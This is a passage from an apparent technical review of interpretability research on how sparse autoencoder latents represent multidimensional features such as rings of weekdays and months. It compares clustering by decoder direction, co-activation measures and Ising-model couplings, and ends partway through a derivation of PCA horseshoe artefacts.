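A new unit direction $u$ lowers the loss on an input if $|u\cdot r|>\lambda$. For a direction midway between the basis vectors, $u\cdot r=\lambda\sqrt d$ on the inputs around it, or $1.41\lambda$ in a plane. If $\lambda$ is small compared with the radius, every direction in the subspace except the basis vectors meets this condition on some inputs, so adding any of them lowers the average loss.

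Dalili and Mahdavi also studied how many latents a $d$-dimensional feature needs when only $k < d$ of them may be active at once. The number grows at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{(d-k)/k}$, where $t$ is the radius and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. For a circle with one active latent at a time, the exponent is 1. With $N$ evenly spaced latents, the largest error is $\sin(\pi/N)$ times the radius, so keeping it below 10% of the radius takes 32 latents.

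Trained SAEs do not always behave this way. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents. But when they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, adding latents stopped helping at about two per dimension, probably one for each end of each axis. The encoder may explain the difference. A latent fires when a weighted sum of the input's coordinates passes a fixed threshold, which picks out a narrow arc only if all points are about equally far from the centre. Otherwise, a distant point at the wrong angle can pass the same threshold as a closer point at the right angle. The proof by Dalili and Mahdavi avoids this problem because it has no encoder and uses the best latent strengths for each input.

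This is a serious difficulty for the method, because the weekday ring does vary in intensity. Four latents at the ends of two perpendicular axes have cosine similarities of 0 and −1, so a search for similar directions would not group any of them together. The weekdays are easier to group for two reasons. They form seven clumps, which makes an SAE more likely to learn a latent for each day, and they share a component along the axis of the cone, which makes their directions more similar.

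Michaud and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Few neighbours were nearly identical. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours did not fire once in more than 250 million tokens. Latents therefore seem to be rarely packed densely along a ring in these SAEs, although clustering needs only moderate similarity.

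### Tests on artificial circles

Engels and colleagues first trained SAEs on points spread evenly around a single circle. With two latents, the SAE had to use both on every input. Latent strengths cannot be negative, so two latents can only reach points in the wedge between their directions. The SAE used its constant offset to shift this wedge so that it covered the whole circle. With ten latents, the offset fell to about zero and the directions spread out around the circle, with only some of the latents active on each input. No position on the circle is special, so the individual directions have no meaning of their own.

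They then trained an SAE with 64 latents on points from two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space, with each point equally likely to come from either circle. For almost every latent that ever fired, the decoder vector lay in one of the two planes. Clustering these vectors by angle into two groups separated the two circles perfectly, and the latents in each group reconstructed their own circle almost exactly.

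This was an easy test. The circles never occurred together, had a fixed radius, and used only four of the ten dimensions, so there was no superposition to undo. Engels and colleagues also gave the algorithm the number of clusters. The experiment shows that the steps work when the assumptions hold, but a language model may violate all of them.

### The procedure

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions, which is their dot product divided by their lengths.
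2. Divide the latents into clusters of similar directions.
3. For each cluster $C$, run the SAE on a large set of activations and discard every input on which no latent in $C$ is active. For the other inputs, keep only what the cluster contributes,
$$x_C=\sum_{i\in C} f_i(x)\,d_i .$$
4. Apply PCA to these partial reconstructions.
5. Inspect the plots by eye, or compute the separability index $S$ and the mixture index $M$ and rank the clusters by $S\,(1-M)$.

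The third step removes the thousands of unrelated features that overlap with the cluster in the full activation, so PCA can find even planes that are rarely relevant, such as the weekday plane.

Engels and colleagues used spectral clustering to group the roughly 25,000 latents of a public SAE trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. This method treats the latents as a network in which latents with similar directions have strong links. It computes eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links, uses them as coordinates for the latents, and runs an ordinary clustering algorithm on those coordinates. They set the number of clusters to 1,000, which gives an average of about 25 latents per cluster.

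Their SAEs for Mistral 7B had 65,536 latents each, so a full table of similarities would have 4.3 billion entries, and they found spectral clustering difficult to run at that size. Instead, they linked each latent to the $k=2$ others with the most similar directions, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected piece of the resulting graph as a cluster. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so six or more latents spaced evenly around a flat ring form one cluster, with opposite sides connected through the neighbours between them.

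Engels and colleagues argue that clusters formed with a similarity threshold span nearly separate subspaces, because any two directions from different clusters have a similarity below the threshold. This argument is weak at a threshold of 0.5, because a vector can have a similarity of only 0.45 with each of five perpendicular vectors and still lie in the space they span.

Limiting each latent to two neighbours can also split a real feature. If an SAE had three nearly identical latents for each day of the week, each latent's two nearest neighbours would be the other two latents for the same day, and the days would form seven separate clusters.

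### What the search found

Engels and colleagues looked at plots of about 500 of the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters and picked out three rings: the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century. When they ranked all 1,000 clusters by $S\,(1-M)$, these came 9th, 28th and 15th. They also sorted the clusters by each index separately and ranked each cluster by the smaller of its two positions. The days, months and years then came 8th, 105th and 12th.

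Under the first ranking, the top 28 clusters include all three rings and 25 other candidates. If the order were random, three given clusters would all land in the top 28 about once in 50,000 tries, so the indices clearly carry information. But the indices measure how a cloud of points fills a plane, and people had chosen these three clusters because they looked like rings in a plane. The result therefore shows that the indices can pick out clear cases that people also recognize by eye, but it is little evidence about shapes that people would miss. The months cluster also drops from 28th to 105th when the two scores are combined differently, so the ranking depends heavily on that choice.

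In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the graph method gave about 2,700 clusters of between 2 and 1,000 latents. Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 of them, and the only rings they found were the days of the week and the months. The ring of days also had a "weekend" region between Saturday and Sunday, and the ring of months included seasons, with "winter" between December and January. Olah proposed this kind of continuity, with points between the main ones, as evidence for a single feature.

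Engels and colleagues varied the clustering settings and compared the resulting clusters with the original weekday cluster using Jaccard similarity, the number of latents two clusters share divided by the number in either. The number of neighbours $k$ had little effect. A low threshold merged nearly all latents into one cluster, and a high one left each latent on its own. The weekday cluster appeared over a fairly wide range of thresholds in between. This check covered only a cluster they had already found, and a different feature could need a different range.

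A small laboratory could run the computation. Running Mistral 7B on a billion tokens and storing the activations took about 60 hours on one V100, a graphics processor from 2017, and training the SAEs took another 36. Each plot took up to 10 minutes for GPT-2 and 20 for Mistral on ordinary processors, or at most 83 hours in total for GPT-2 and 667 for Mistral, which a cluster of machines can share. The human work is harder to divide, because somebody had to look at about 2,500 plots to find five rings.

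### How a partial reconstruction can draw an arc

The third step of the procedure can produce an apparent curve that isn't in the network. It keeps only inputs that activate the cluster and represents each one as a sum of similar vectors with non-negative weights, so the resulting points can lie only in the cone between those vectors.

Suppose three latents have decoder vectors of length 1 in a plane, at 0, 50 and 100 degrees. Neighbouring vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.64 and the outer two have a similarity of −0.17, so the graph method would link the three latents in a chain. Suppose also that most inputs activate a single latent with strength 1, and that some activate two neighbours with strength ½ each.

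| Active latents | Angle of the reconstruction | Distance from the origin |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0° | 1.00 |
| First and second | 25° | 0.91 |
| Second | 50° | 1.00 |
| Second and third | 75° | 0.91 |
| Third | 100° | 1.00 |

The five points trace an arc, and none of them is more than 10% closer to the origin than the unit circle. The three latents need not be positions on a common scale, however. They could be three separate features with overlapping directions, such as three kinds of proper name. Overlap alone would often make neighbouring latents fire together. An input exactly along the first direction has 64% of its length along the second, which may be enough to activate the second latent too.

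The arc depends on the two outer latents not firing together. If they did, each with strength ½, the point would lie at 50 degrees and 0.64 from the origin, well inside the curve. A longer chain that closes on itself would produce a ring in the same way. The filter helps keep the middle empty by discarding inputs that activate none of the latents, which would all land at the origin.

One way to check a shape is to use the cluster only to choose a subspace, then project the complete activations onto it. Bhalla and colleagues compared this projection with the partial reconstruction for days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B, using three latents for each concept. The projection recovered the continuous shape more faithfully, but it also includes any other features that contribute to the same subspace.

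The weekday ring in Mistral 7B passes this check. Engels and colleagues projected complete activations from prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" onto the plane they had found by clustering. The days again formed a circle, so the partial reconstruction did not create the ring.

### Later searches

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, used decoder directions to look for simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts). Small transformers trained on artificial sequences are known to use simplices to represent uncertainty. Each corner represents a possible hidden state of the process that generates the sequences, and a point inside the simplex gives a probability for each state.

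Levinson's clustering assigns every decoder direction to the nearest of a fixed number of low-dimensional subspaces, refits the subspaces, and repeats. Two perpendicular directions can belong to the same cluster if they lie in the same fitted subspace, which removes one weakness of grouping by cosine similarity. On a toy transformer with five known components, the method recovered all five at its best settings, with an average R² of 0.61.

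Levinson ran the procedure on a Gemma 2 9B SAE with 16,384 latents, once with 512 clusters and once with 768, and found 13 candidates. The first test was whether a point's position in the simplex predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single latent in the cluster did. Five candidates passed on at least one of two sets of inputs. Levinson also pushed activations towards a corner of the simplex and checked whether the text changed as expected. One of the five, a cluster of six latents related to grammatical person, scored highest on this second test.

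| Search | Clusters formed | Candidates examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues, GPT-2 small | 1,000 | about 500 plots | 3 rings |
| Engels and colleagues, Mistral 7B | about 2,700 | about 2,000 plots | 2 rings |
| Levinson, Gemma 2 9B | 512 and 768 | 13 after automatic screening | 5 pass the prediction test |

Levinson also formed groups of randomly chosen latents, with the same sizes as the real clusters. Three random groups passed the geometric screening that 13 real clusters had passed, so perhaps three of the 13 passed by chance. None of the three random groups passed the prediction test, which Levinson treats as the central result, but the numbers are too small to support much. Five groups passed that test, all of them real clusters. If the 13 real and three random groups had been equally likely to pass, all five would be real clusters 29% of the time.

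The comparison also favoured the real clusters, which had 4 to 26 latents while the random groups had 17 to 51, because the best latent in a larger group is harder to beat. And several unrelated latents combined could outperform any one of them, so passing the test does not prove that a cluster is a single feature.

Other work uses decoder directions without partial reconstructions. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) uses autoencoders whose latents depend on products of two projections of the activation. It looks for a latent that interacts about equally strongly with several others, and combines the top ten into one composite latent. This requires only the trained weights, so the grouping does not depend on the choice of input text.

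Dalili and Mahdavi clustered the latents of the GPT-2 and Mistral SAEs again to measure redundancy. For each cluster of more than three latents, they divided the number of latents by the number of principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance in the decoder directions. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral. Even ten perpendicular directions, which have no redundancy, would give a ratio of 10/8, or 1.25, so the Mistral clusters are only moderately redundant.

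They also trained an SAE variant with built-in groups, which makes clustering unnecessary. In GPT-2, one of its six-dimensional groups responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. Built-in groups can therefore merge features that Engels and colleagues found in separate clusters.

### Why the search found so few features

Later work bears on each of the four reasons that Engels and colleagues suggested for their low yield.

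They may have failed to understand some high-scoring candidates. One of their top-ranked GPT-2 clusters fired on the word "such", and its points seemed to be arranged partly by the word that came next, a pattern that is harder to notice than a ring of weekdays. Similarly, Levinson's cluster with the most consistent advantage in the prediction test had 26 latents and no clear interpretation. It may track something real that has no simple name, or combine several unrelated distinctions.

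Most multidimensional features may also need more than two dimensions, but the plots that Engels and colleagues inspected showed only two principal components at a time. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that five dimensions capture most of the composite latents in layer 18 of Qwen 3.5, a language model from Alibaba. Many of those latents need only one dimension, but a long tail needs more.

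The evidence that the clustering was too weak is more direct. Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder similarity failed to group latents belonging to three known concepts. A concept can also involve far more latents than a small cluster holds. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents in the Mistral SAE that respond to names of months, and the 12 most important supplied only 28% of the total activation. In GPT-2, they tested how well a few units identify which member of a family a text mentions, such as which weekday. A single built-in group of six dimensions was right 86% of the time, compared with 69% for up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE.

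The remaining possibility, that models contain few such features, now looks less likely. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* describes abundant non-linear structure, although its plots often show several overlapping directions sharing one latent, and those could be separate features. Bhalla and colleagues chose concepts in advance and found smooth curves for age and temperature in Llama 3.1 8B, and a curved surface for colour. Engels and colleagues found none of these among the roughly 2,500 clusters they inspected, but they searched different models.

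## Grouping latents by which ones fire together

Grouping by decoder direction misses latents that together represent one feature but point in different directions. The way these latents fire can still reveal the group. Two perpendicular latents that span the plane of a ring fire on the same inputs, while latents that cover separate stretches of the ring never fire together. Several researchers have therefore searched for features in co-activation statistics.

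### Measures of co-activation

Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which latent $i$ fires, and $p_{ij}$ the share on which $i$ and $j$ both fire. The table gives four common measures and their values for three pairs of latents. In the first two pairs, each latent fires on 1% of inputs. In the third pair, latent $i$ fires on 1% of inputs, latent $j$ fires on 10%, and $i$ fires only when $j$ does.

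| Measure | Formula | Independent | Never together | $i$ only within $j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability of $j$ given $i$ | $p_{ij}/p_i$ | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| Jaccard coefficient | $p_{ij}/(p_i+p_j-p_{ij})$ | 0.005 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Phi coefficient | $(p_{ij}-p_ip_j)/\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}$ | 0 | −0.01 | 0.30 |
| Pointwise mutual information | $\log_2\big(p_{ij}/(p_ip_j)\big)$ | 0 bits | −∞ | 3.3 bits |

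The Pearson correlation between two latents is the covariance of their activation strengths divided by the product of the strengths' standard deviations. Phi is the same calculation with each strength replaced by 1 if the latent is on and 0 if it is off.

Conditional probability depends on the direction. In the last column, it is 1 for $j$ given $i$ but 0.1 for $i$ given $j$. It is also high for any latent $j$ that fires on nearly everything. Phi corrects for this, but it stays near zero when rare latents exclude each other. Two latents that each fire on 1% of inputs and never fire together score −0.01, which is easy to mistake for independence. Pointwise mutual information detects exclusion but is unstable for rare events. If two latents each fire 100 times in a million tokens, firing together once gives them a score of 6.6 bits.

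*MetaSAEs* (2026) uses phi to measure how well a new training method prevents latents from overlapping in meaning. It argues that changes in firing rates alone cannot change phi, because the formula divides by them. This is true for independent latents but not for nested ones. In the last column, if latent $j$ fired on 2% of inputs instead of 10%, phi would rise from 0.30 to 0.70, although $i$ would still fire only when $j$ did.

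### From topics to small clusters

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used co-activation to look for large-scale structure in an SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted two latents as firing together if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. They then used spectral clustering on phi to divide the latents into two or three groups, which they call lobes. One lobe was most active on code and mathematics.

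Li and colleagues found that the lobes also matched the latents' decoder directions, and that phi gave a better match than the other measures they tried. When they shuffled the labels of the direction-based clusters, the agreement fell by 954 standard deviations. When they replaced the decoder directions with random ones, a classifier that predicted lobes from directions did worse by 74 standard deviations. These figures rule out chance, but with so many latents even a weak association would be many standard deviations from zero. A lobe is also far larger than a ring of weekdays. A block of 256 tokens usually stays on one topic, so latents that never fire on the same token can still count as firing together.

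*SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, a project Clarke presented in 2024, found smaller clusters of latents that fired together in GPT-2 small. These clusters mapped out interpretable subspaces, such as position within a web address, though most of the latents still had a clear meaning alone. The clusters became smaller and less common in SAEs with more latents, and Clarke suggests that they are largely a product of small SAEs with coarse latents. If so, a search for multidimensional features that relies on co-activation may be finding limitations of the SAE.

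### How a shared topic misleads

Raw co-activation also groups latents that merely share a topic. Suppose latent $T$ fires on cooking texts, latent $A$ on ovens and latent $B$ on butter. In 1,000 passages, they fire as follows.

| | $A$ and $B$ | $A$ only | $B$ only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ active | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| $T$ inactive | 1 | 29 | 29 | 841 |
| All passages | 26 | 54 | 54 | 866 |

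Overall, $A$ and $B$ each fire on 80 passages. If they were independent, they would fire together on 6.4 passages, but they do so on 26. Phi is 0.27 and the pointwise mutual information is 2.0 bits. Both measures suggest that the two latents belong together. Within each row for $T$, however, they are exactly independent, so the topic produces the whole association. Among cooking texts, for example, a mention of an oven doesn't make a mention of butter more likely.

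Bhalla and colleagues remove such indirect associations with the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets and neuroscientists later applied to the firing of nerve cells. It sets $s_i=+1$ if latent $i$ fires and $s_i=-1$ if it does not, and gives each combination the probability

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_is_j+\sum_i h_i\,s_i\Big).$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct association between $i$ and $j$ with all other latents held fixed, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent given the rest. If $n_{11}$, $n_{10}$, $n_{01}$ and $n_{00}$ are the counts in one row of the table, then

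$$J_{AB}=\tfrac14\ln\frac{n_{11}\,n_{00}}{n_{10}\,n_{01}} .$$

The fraction equals 1 in both rows for $T$, so $J_{AB}=0$. $A$ and $B$ each have a coupling of 0.84 with $T$, which correctly places the topic at the centre.

This correction works only if some latent tracks the topic. Without $T$ in the model, $J_{AB}=0.51$ (bottom row), so $A$ and $B$ again appear to be linked. SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly and may have no single latent for a given topic, so a coupling can still reflect a shared cause.

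### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can hold a curved shape, and each predicts different signs for the couplings.

In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the shape's subspace and fires on every point. The group has no more latents than the shape has embedding dimensions, so a flat ring needs two. All the couplings are positive.

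In shattering, each latent responds to one patch of the shape. As the input moves around a ring of weekdays, one latent switches off and the next switches on. The latents don't fire together, so the couplings between them are negative.

Dilution is the intermediate case, in which several latents fire on each point and the active set changes gradually along the shape. Couplings are positive between latents for the same region and negative between latents for distant regions. The group may contain ten times as many latents as the shape has dimensions.

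To tell these cases apart, Bhalla and colleagues average the signs of the couplings within a group $G$. They call the result the signed cohesion:

$$\rho(G)=\frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}}\sum_{a<b}\operatorname{sign}(J_{ab}).$$

| Case | Size of the group | Signed cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | about the embedding dimension | near +1 |
| Shattering | much larger | near −1 |
| Dilution | much larger | in between |

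Some arrangements that use few latents do not fit the scheme well. For example, Michaud and colleagues' SAEs probably learned four latents for a ring of varying size, one at each end of two axes. Of the six pairs of latents, the two pairs at opposite ends of an axis never fire together. The other four pairs fire together only when the ring is present, so their couplings should be positive. The signed cohesion is then $(4-2)/6=0.33$. Whether this counts as capture or dilution depends on a threshold that the definition does not specify.

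Bhalla and colleagues also prove that an accurate SAE captures a shape if the shape lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace spanned by exactly $k$ of the decoder directions, and if no two decoder directions in the SAE have a cosine similarity of $1/(2k-1)$ or more. For a ring this limit is 1/3, an angle of about 71 degrees. The SAEs for Mistral 7B don't meet this second condition, since many of their latents are less than 60 degrees apart. The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealized procedure that chooses latents one at a time and may give them negative strengths. The proof is therefore of little use for predicting when a trained SAE will capture a shape.

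### The procedure

1. Run the SAE on many activations and record only whether each latent fires.
2. Fit the Ising model. Computing its probabilities exactly requires a sum over every combination of latents, $2^{512}$ terms for a small SAE with 512. Bhalla and colleagues instead maximize the pseudo-likelihood, which multiplies the probabilities of each latent's state given all the others. Each factor is a logistic regression,
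$$P(s_i=+1\mid\text{rest})=\sigma\Big(2h_i+2\sum_{j\ne i}J_{ij}s_j\Big),$$
where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function.
3. Choose how strongly to push weak couplings to zero. The criterion is the extended Bayesian information criterion (EBIC), which rewards a good fit and penalizes each non-zero coupling. It has a setting $\gamma$ that makes the penalty grow with the number of latents, and Bhalla and colleagues use $\gamma=0.5$.
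4. Divide the latents into groups with the Louvain method, which repeatedly moves and merges nodes of a network so that more of the link strength falls within groups than chance would produce. The links are the absolute values $|J_{ij}|$, because in a shattered shape the negative couplings hold the group together.
5. Apply PCA to the activation strengths within each group and look for a sharp drop in the eigenvalues after the first few. Such a gap suggests that the group traces out a low-dimensional shape.

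Fitting all the couplings takes a lot of computation. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, and each logistic regression has 32,767 predictors.

Rare features also need a lot of data. Suppose the latents for Monday and Tuesday each fire on one token in 10,000. If they were independent, they would fire together about ten times in a billion tokens. Never firing together is therefore weak evidence of exclusion, and including a coupling for it improves the log-likelihood by only about 10. With 32,768 latents and a billion tokens, the standard EBIC formula requires an improvement of roughly 15.6 per coupling, so it would tend to set this one to zero. The evidence would be much stronger if there were also a latent that fired for all seven days of the week. When that latent is active, each day's latent has a one in seven chance of firing, so two independent ones would fire together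 about 14,000 times, and never doing so would be overwhelming evidence of exclusion. Cleanly shattered rare features may therefore be the hardest for the method to find, even though in theory they have the strongest negative couplings.

The last step creates another problem for shattered shapes. If seven latents fire one at a time, equally often and always with the same strength, PCA on the strengths gives six equal eigenvalues and no early gap. A ring of weekdays and seven unrelated categories give the same result, because the strengths contain no information about order. A real ring passes the check only if neighbouring latents overlap. Otherwise, the ring appears only after multiplying the strengths by the decoder directions.

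The Louvain method also places each latent in exactly one group, so a latent that helps represent two features must be missing from the group for at least one of them.

### A test with 48 known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data. They took eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, scaled all 48 shapes to the same typical size, and placed them in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each input was the sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus very slight noise. They trained nine SAEs with 512 latents each on two million inputs. Each SAE used a different value of $k$ between 3 and 25, where $k$ is the fixed number of latents allowed to fire on each input.

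To measure capture, they used a restricted $R^2$. For each shape, they selected the inputs that contained it and chose $n$ latents one after another, each time taking the decoder direction that explained most of the variance still unexplained. They then kept the strengths of only these latents and compared the resulting reconstruction $\hat m_j$ with the shape's true contribution $m_j$ to input $j$:

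$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_j\|m_j-\hat m_j\|^2}{\sum_j\|m_j-\bar m\|^2},$$

where $\bar m$ is the average contribution. A value near 1 when $n$ equals the embedding dimension means that the SAE has captured the shape compactly.

The restricted $R^2$ was highest near $k=4$ and fell on either side. Bhalla and colleagues describe a progression from shattering at low $k$, through capture, to dilution at high $k$. The peak is at a surprisingly low $k$. The eight types have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6 (counting a segment as 1), so spanning four shapes at once should take about ten active latents, but $k=4$ allows only one per shape. The couplings grouped most cleanly at $k$ between about 8 and 16, closer to that estimate.

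The groups matched the true shapes, and reconstructions from them had the right form for every type of shape, even for SAEs that had not captured the shapes compactly. The method therefore works when the data are sums of a few independent shapes. But the test involves little superposition, because the embedding dimensions of all 48 shapes add up to about 126 and the space has 128. A language model probably has far more features than would fit in its space with so little superposition. The four shapes were also chosen independently each time, so no shared topics could link them.

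### Results on Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They had already prepared prompts for nine concepts: colours, temperature, age, geography, days, years, formality, sentence length and political bias. They could steer the model's output along several of the resulting shapes. The restricted $R^2$ on real activations kept rising well after the number of latents had passed the shape's dimension, which indicates dilution.

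When the inputs were years, many SAEs had some latents that fired on years with a particular final digit and others that indicated the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the research took place, describes a latent labelled as cold weather that fires at one end of the temperature curve and another for extreme heat that fires at the other end.

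For unsupervised discovery, the researchers applied the Ising procedure to an SAE with 32,768 latents, with an average of 64 active per token. They report that temperature, colours and political bias appeared as separate groups, but weekdays are not among these examples. The procedure also found a shape they had not been looking for, which represents uncertainty in scientific writing, such as the size of a measurement error. This is an encouraging sign that the method can find features nobody has thought to test for, but it is a single example that the researchers interpreted after seeing it. They give no estimate of how many of the discovered groups are real.

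They also compared five ways of measuring similarity between latents: decoder cosine similarity, conditional probability, Pearson correlation, pointwise mutual information and Ising couplings. Ising couplings and conditional probability separated the latents for colours, days and temperature most cleanly. Decoder cosine similarity and Pearson correlation failed to separate them.

This comparison is too small to establish a general ranking because it used three latents for each of three concepts, which gives 36 pairs, only nine of them within a concept. The researchers chose the latents using labelled data, so the test shows how well each measure groups latents already known to be relevant, but not whether it can find them among 32,768.

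The choice of latents may also have put decoder similarity at a disadvantage. If the researchers used the same stepwise selection as for the restricted $R^2$, each new latent was chosen to explain what the previous ones had left over, which favours latents with dissimilar directions. The concepts were also easy to separate by co-activation, since a token about temperature seldom concerns a colour or a weekday. Days and months would have been a harder test because they often appear in the same phrase. Conditional probability did about as well as the couplings with a tiny fraction of the computation. However, the Ising model's main advantage is that it discounts shared topics and latents that fire everywhere, and nine specialized latents are a poor test of this.

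Bhalla and colleagues call recovery after training "possible but unreliable". Latents that respond to several unrelated things make the couplings less clear, so Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround until someone designs a replacement for SAEs that uses shapes as its basic units. Goodfire also doubts that processing SAE directions afterwards is the most efficient approach.

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) instead divides activation space into up to 32,000 regions, each with a centre and ten directions of local variation. The centres and directions are learned jointly, so researchers don't have to guess which directions within a region belong together. But Shafran and colleagues found that broad concepts such as emotions spread over several neighbouring regions, so researchers still have to decide which regions to combine for these concepts.

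### Categories and hierarchies produce the same couplings

Couplings show that latents depend on each other, but this dependence doesn't require a curved shape. For example, the Ising procedure can group dog breeds as readily as weekdays because the members of each set exclude each other, even though the breeds don't form a ring.

Broad and narrow concepts cause a similar problem. *Broken Latents* describes a toy model with four perpendicular features, in which a "parent" feature was always present when its "child" was. The SAE learned a latent that fired when the parent was present without the child. Similarly, a general dog latent would not fire when the text mentions a poodle. The general latent and the poodle latent would then never fire together, as if they covered separate stretches of a curve.

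If the parent latent does fire with its children, the couplings can look like dilution. Suppose the parent is a latent for music and its children are latents for seven mutually exclusive genres. The parent should have positive couplings with all seven children, and the 21 pairs of children should have negative couplings. The signed cohesion is then $(7-21)/28=-0.5$, which is in the range for dilution if the threshold for shattering is below $-0.5$.

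Such families are common. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports 114,762 parent-child pairs in an SAE with 131,072 latents, including chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns. The final PCA check should reject many of these families, since unrelated genres do not lie on a low-dimensional curve. It will not reject all of them, because genres that often appear together can produce a curve even when the model has no special geometry for them.

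### Evidence for separate one-dimensional features

In the same paper, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that most representations consist of separate one-dimensional features after all. They prove that if such "atomic" features exist, SAEs of increasing size should recover a growing set of them, starting with the most common. A latent found by a small SAE should therefore reappear in every larger one. If SAEs were instead tiling curved shapes, we might expect larger SAEs to replace coarse tiles with finer ones.

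They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, Google's Gemini and Nvidia's Nemotron. They counted two decoder directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of decoder directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs.

This threshold is too loose to rule out tiling. If four or more latents are evenly spaced around a ring, every direction in its plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.71. If each larger SAE divided the ring into more latents, the ring would still pass the test, even though none of its latents was a fundamental unit.

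The researchers also compared activation strengths on the same texts, which is a better test. They counted a latent as persisting if the correlation was at least 0.7. If a larger SAE split a tile into two equal halves, each half would have an on-off correlation of about 0.71 with the original, but after a split into four the correlation would be 0.50. By this measure, 59.7% of Gemini latents and 66.4% of Nemotron latents persisted, even though the largest SAE compared had 32 times as many latents as the smallest. This is good evidence that most latents do not keep splitting. A minority still might, and a few hundred multidimensional features would hardly affect the percentages.

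Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also explain why some latents point in similar directions. A small SAE may merge a broad feature with each of several narrow ones, and the resulting latents then share a component. They call these mixtures "molecules" and predict that a larger SAE will separate them. For latents that detect words beginning with "a", "ab", "ap" and so on, the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in one with 131,072. The larger SAE also had twice as many active latents per text, so size may not be the only cause. Clarke similarly found that clusters shrink in wider SAEs, so any search for groups is probably worth repeating with a larger SAE.

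Bhalla and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about stability. When they compared SAEs of different designs, the decoder directions matched poorly, but the SAEs arranged inputs along a given concept in largely the same way. They infer that the shapes are stable, unlike the latents. The two findings are compatible because the studies tested different things. Bhalla and colleagues varied the SAE's design and examined nine chosen concepts, while the other study varied the SAE's size, counted every latent, and used a different kind of model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg say the layer activations of language models are a natural place to test their theory next.

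The two accounts conflict most directly over rings and colour wheels. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg selected 12 month-related latents and ran the SAE on the 366 dates of a leap year. PCA on the 12 activation strengths, without any decoder directions, gave a ring like the one in the original embeddings. Eight colour latents similarly reproduced the arrangement of 374 colours. The researchers conclude that separate features can produce a curved shape simply because their activations are correlated.

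That conclusion is sound, but these examples don't show that the features are separate, because latents that tile a single ring would also overlap with their neighbours, and their strengths would trace the same curve. The selection was also exploratory. The researchers picked the latents by inspection and removed pale, dark and greyish colours, which would have filled the middle of a colour wheel.

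This analysis deliberately leaves out the decoder directions, but they could help to decide whether twelve month latents tile one flat ring or represent twelve separate features. Latents that tile a flat ring should have directions confined to two or three dimensions, whereas separate features would normally need about twelve. PCA on each group's decoder directions would distinguish these cases, unless the separate features themselves lie in a plane, as the months do in Prieto and colleagues' toy network.

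## Curves that principal component analysis produces from smooth data

PCA produces smooth curves whenever items have an order and resemble their neighbours more than they resemble distant items. The rings of months that it produced from raw word lists and from the strengths of twelve SAE latents are examples. Items on a ring, such as months, form a circle, while items on a line, such as years, form an arch, which statisticians call a horseshoe.

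### From similarity to a circle or an arch

A PCA plot depends only on how similar the items are to each other. Suppose each of $n$ items has one activation $x_i$, and let $\mu$ be the mean. Collect the inner products in a table:

$$G_{ij}=(x_i-\mu)\cdot(x_j-\mu).$$

If $u_k$ is a unit eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, then item $i$ has the coordinate $\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,u_k(i)$ on component $k$. Two data sets with the same $G$ therefore give the same plot, even if different processes produced them.

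Now put the items on a ring and let their similarity depend only on the number of steps between them, so that $G_{ij}=g(i-j)$. Each row of the table is the row above it shifted by one place. Mathematicians call this a circulant matrix, and its eigenvectors are waves:

$$\sum_j g(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{n}=\hat g(k)\cos\frac{2\pi ki}{n},\qquad \hat g(k)=\sum_m g(m)\cos\frac{2\pi km}{n}.$$

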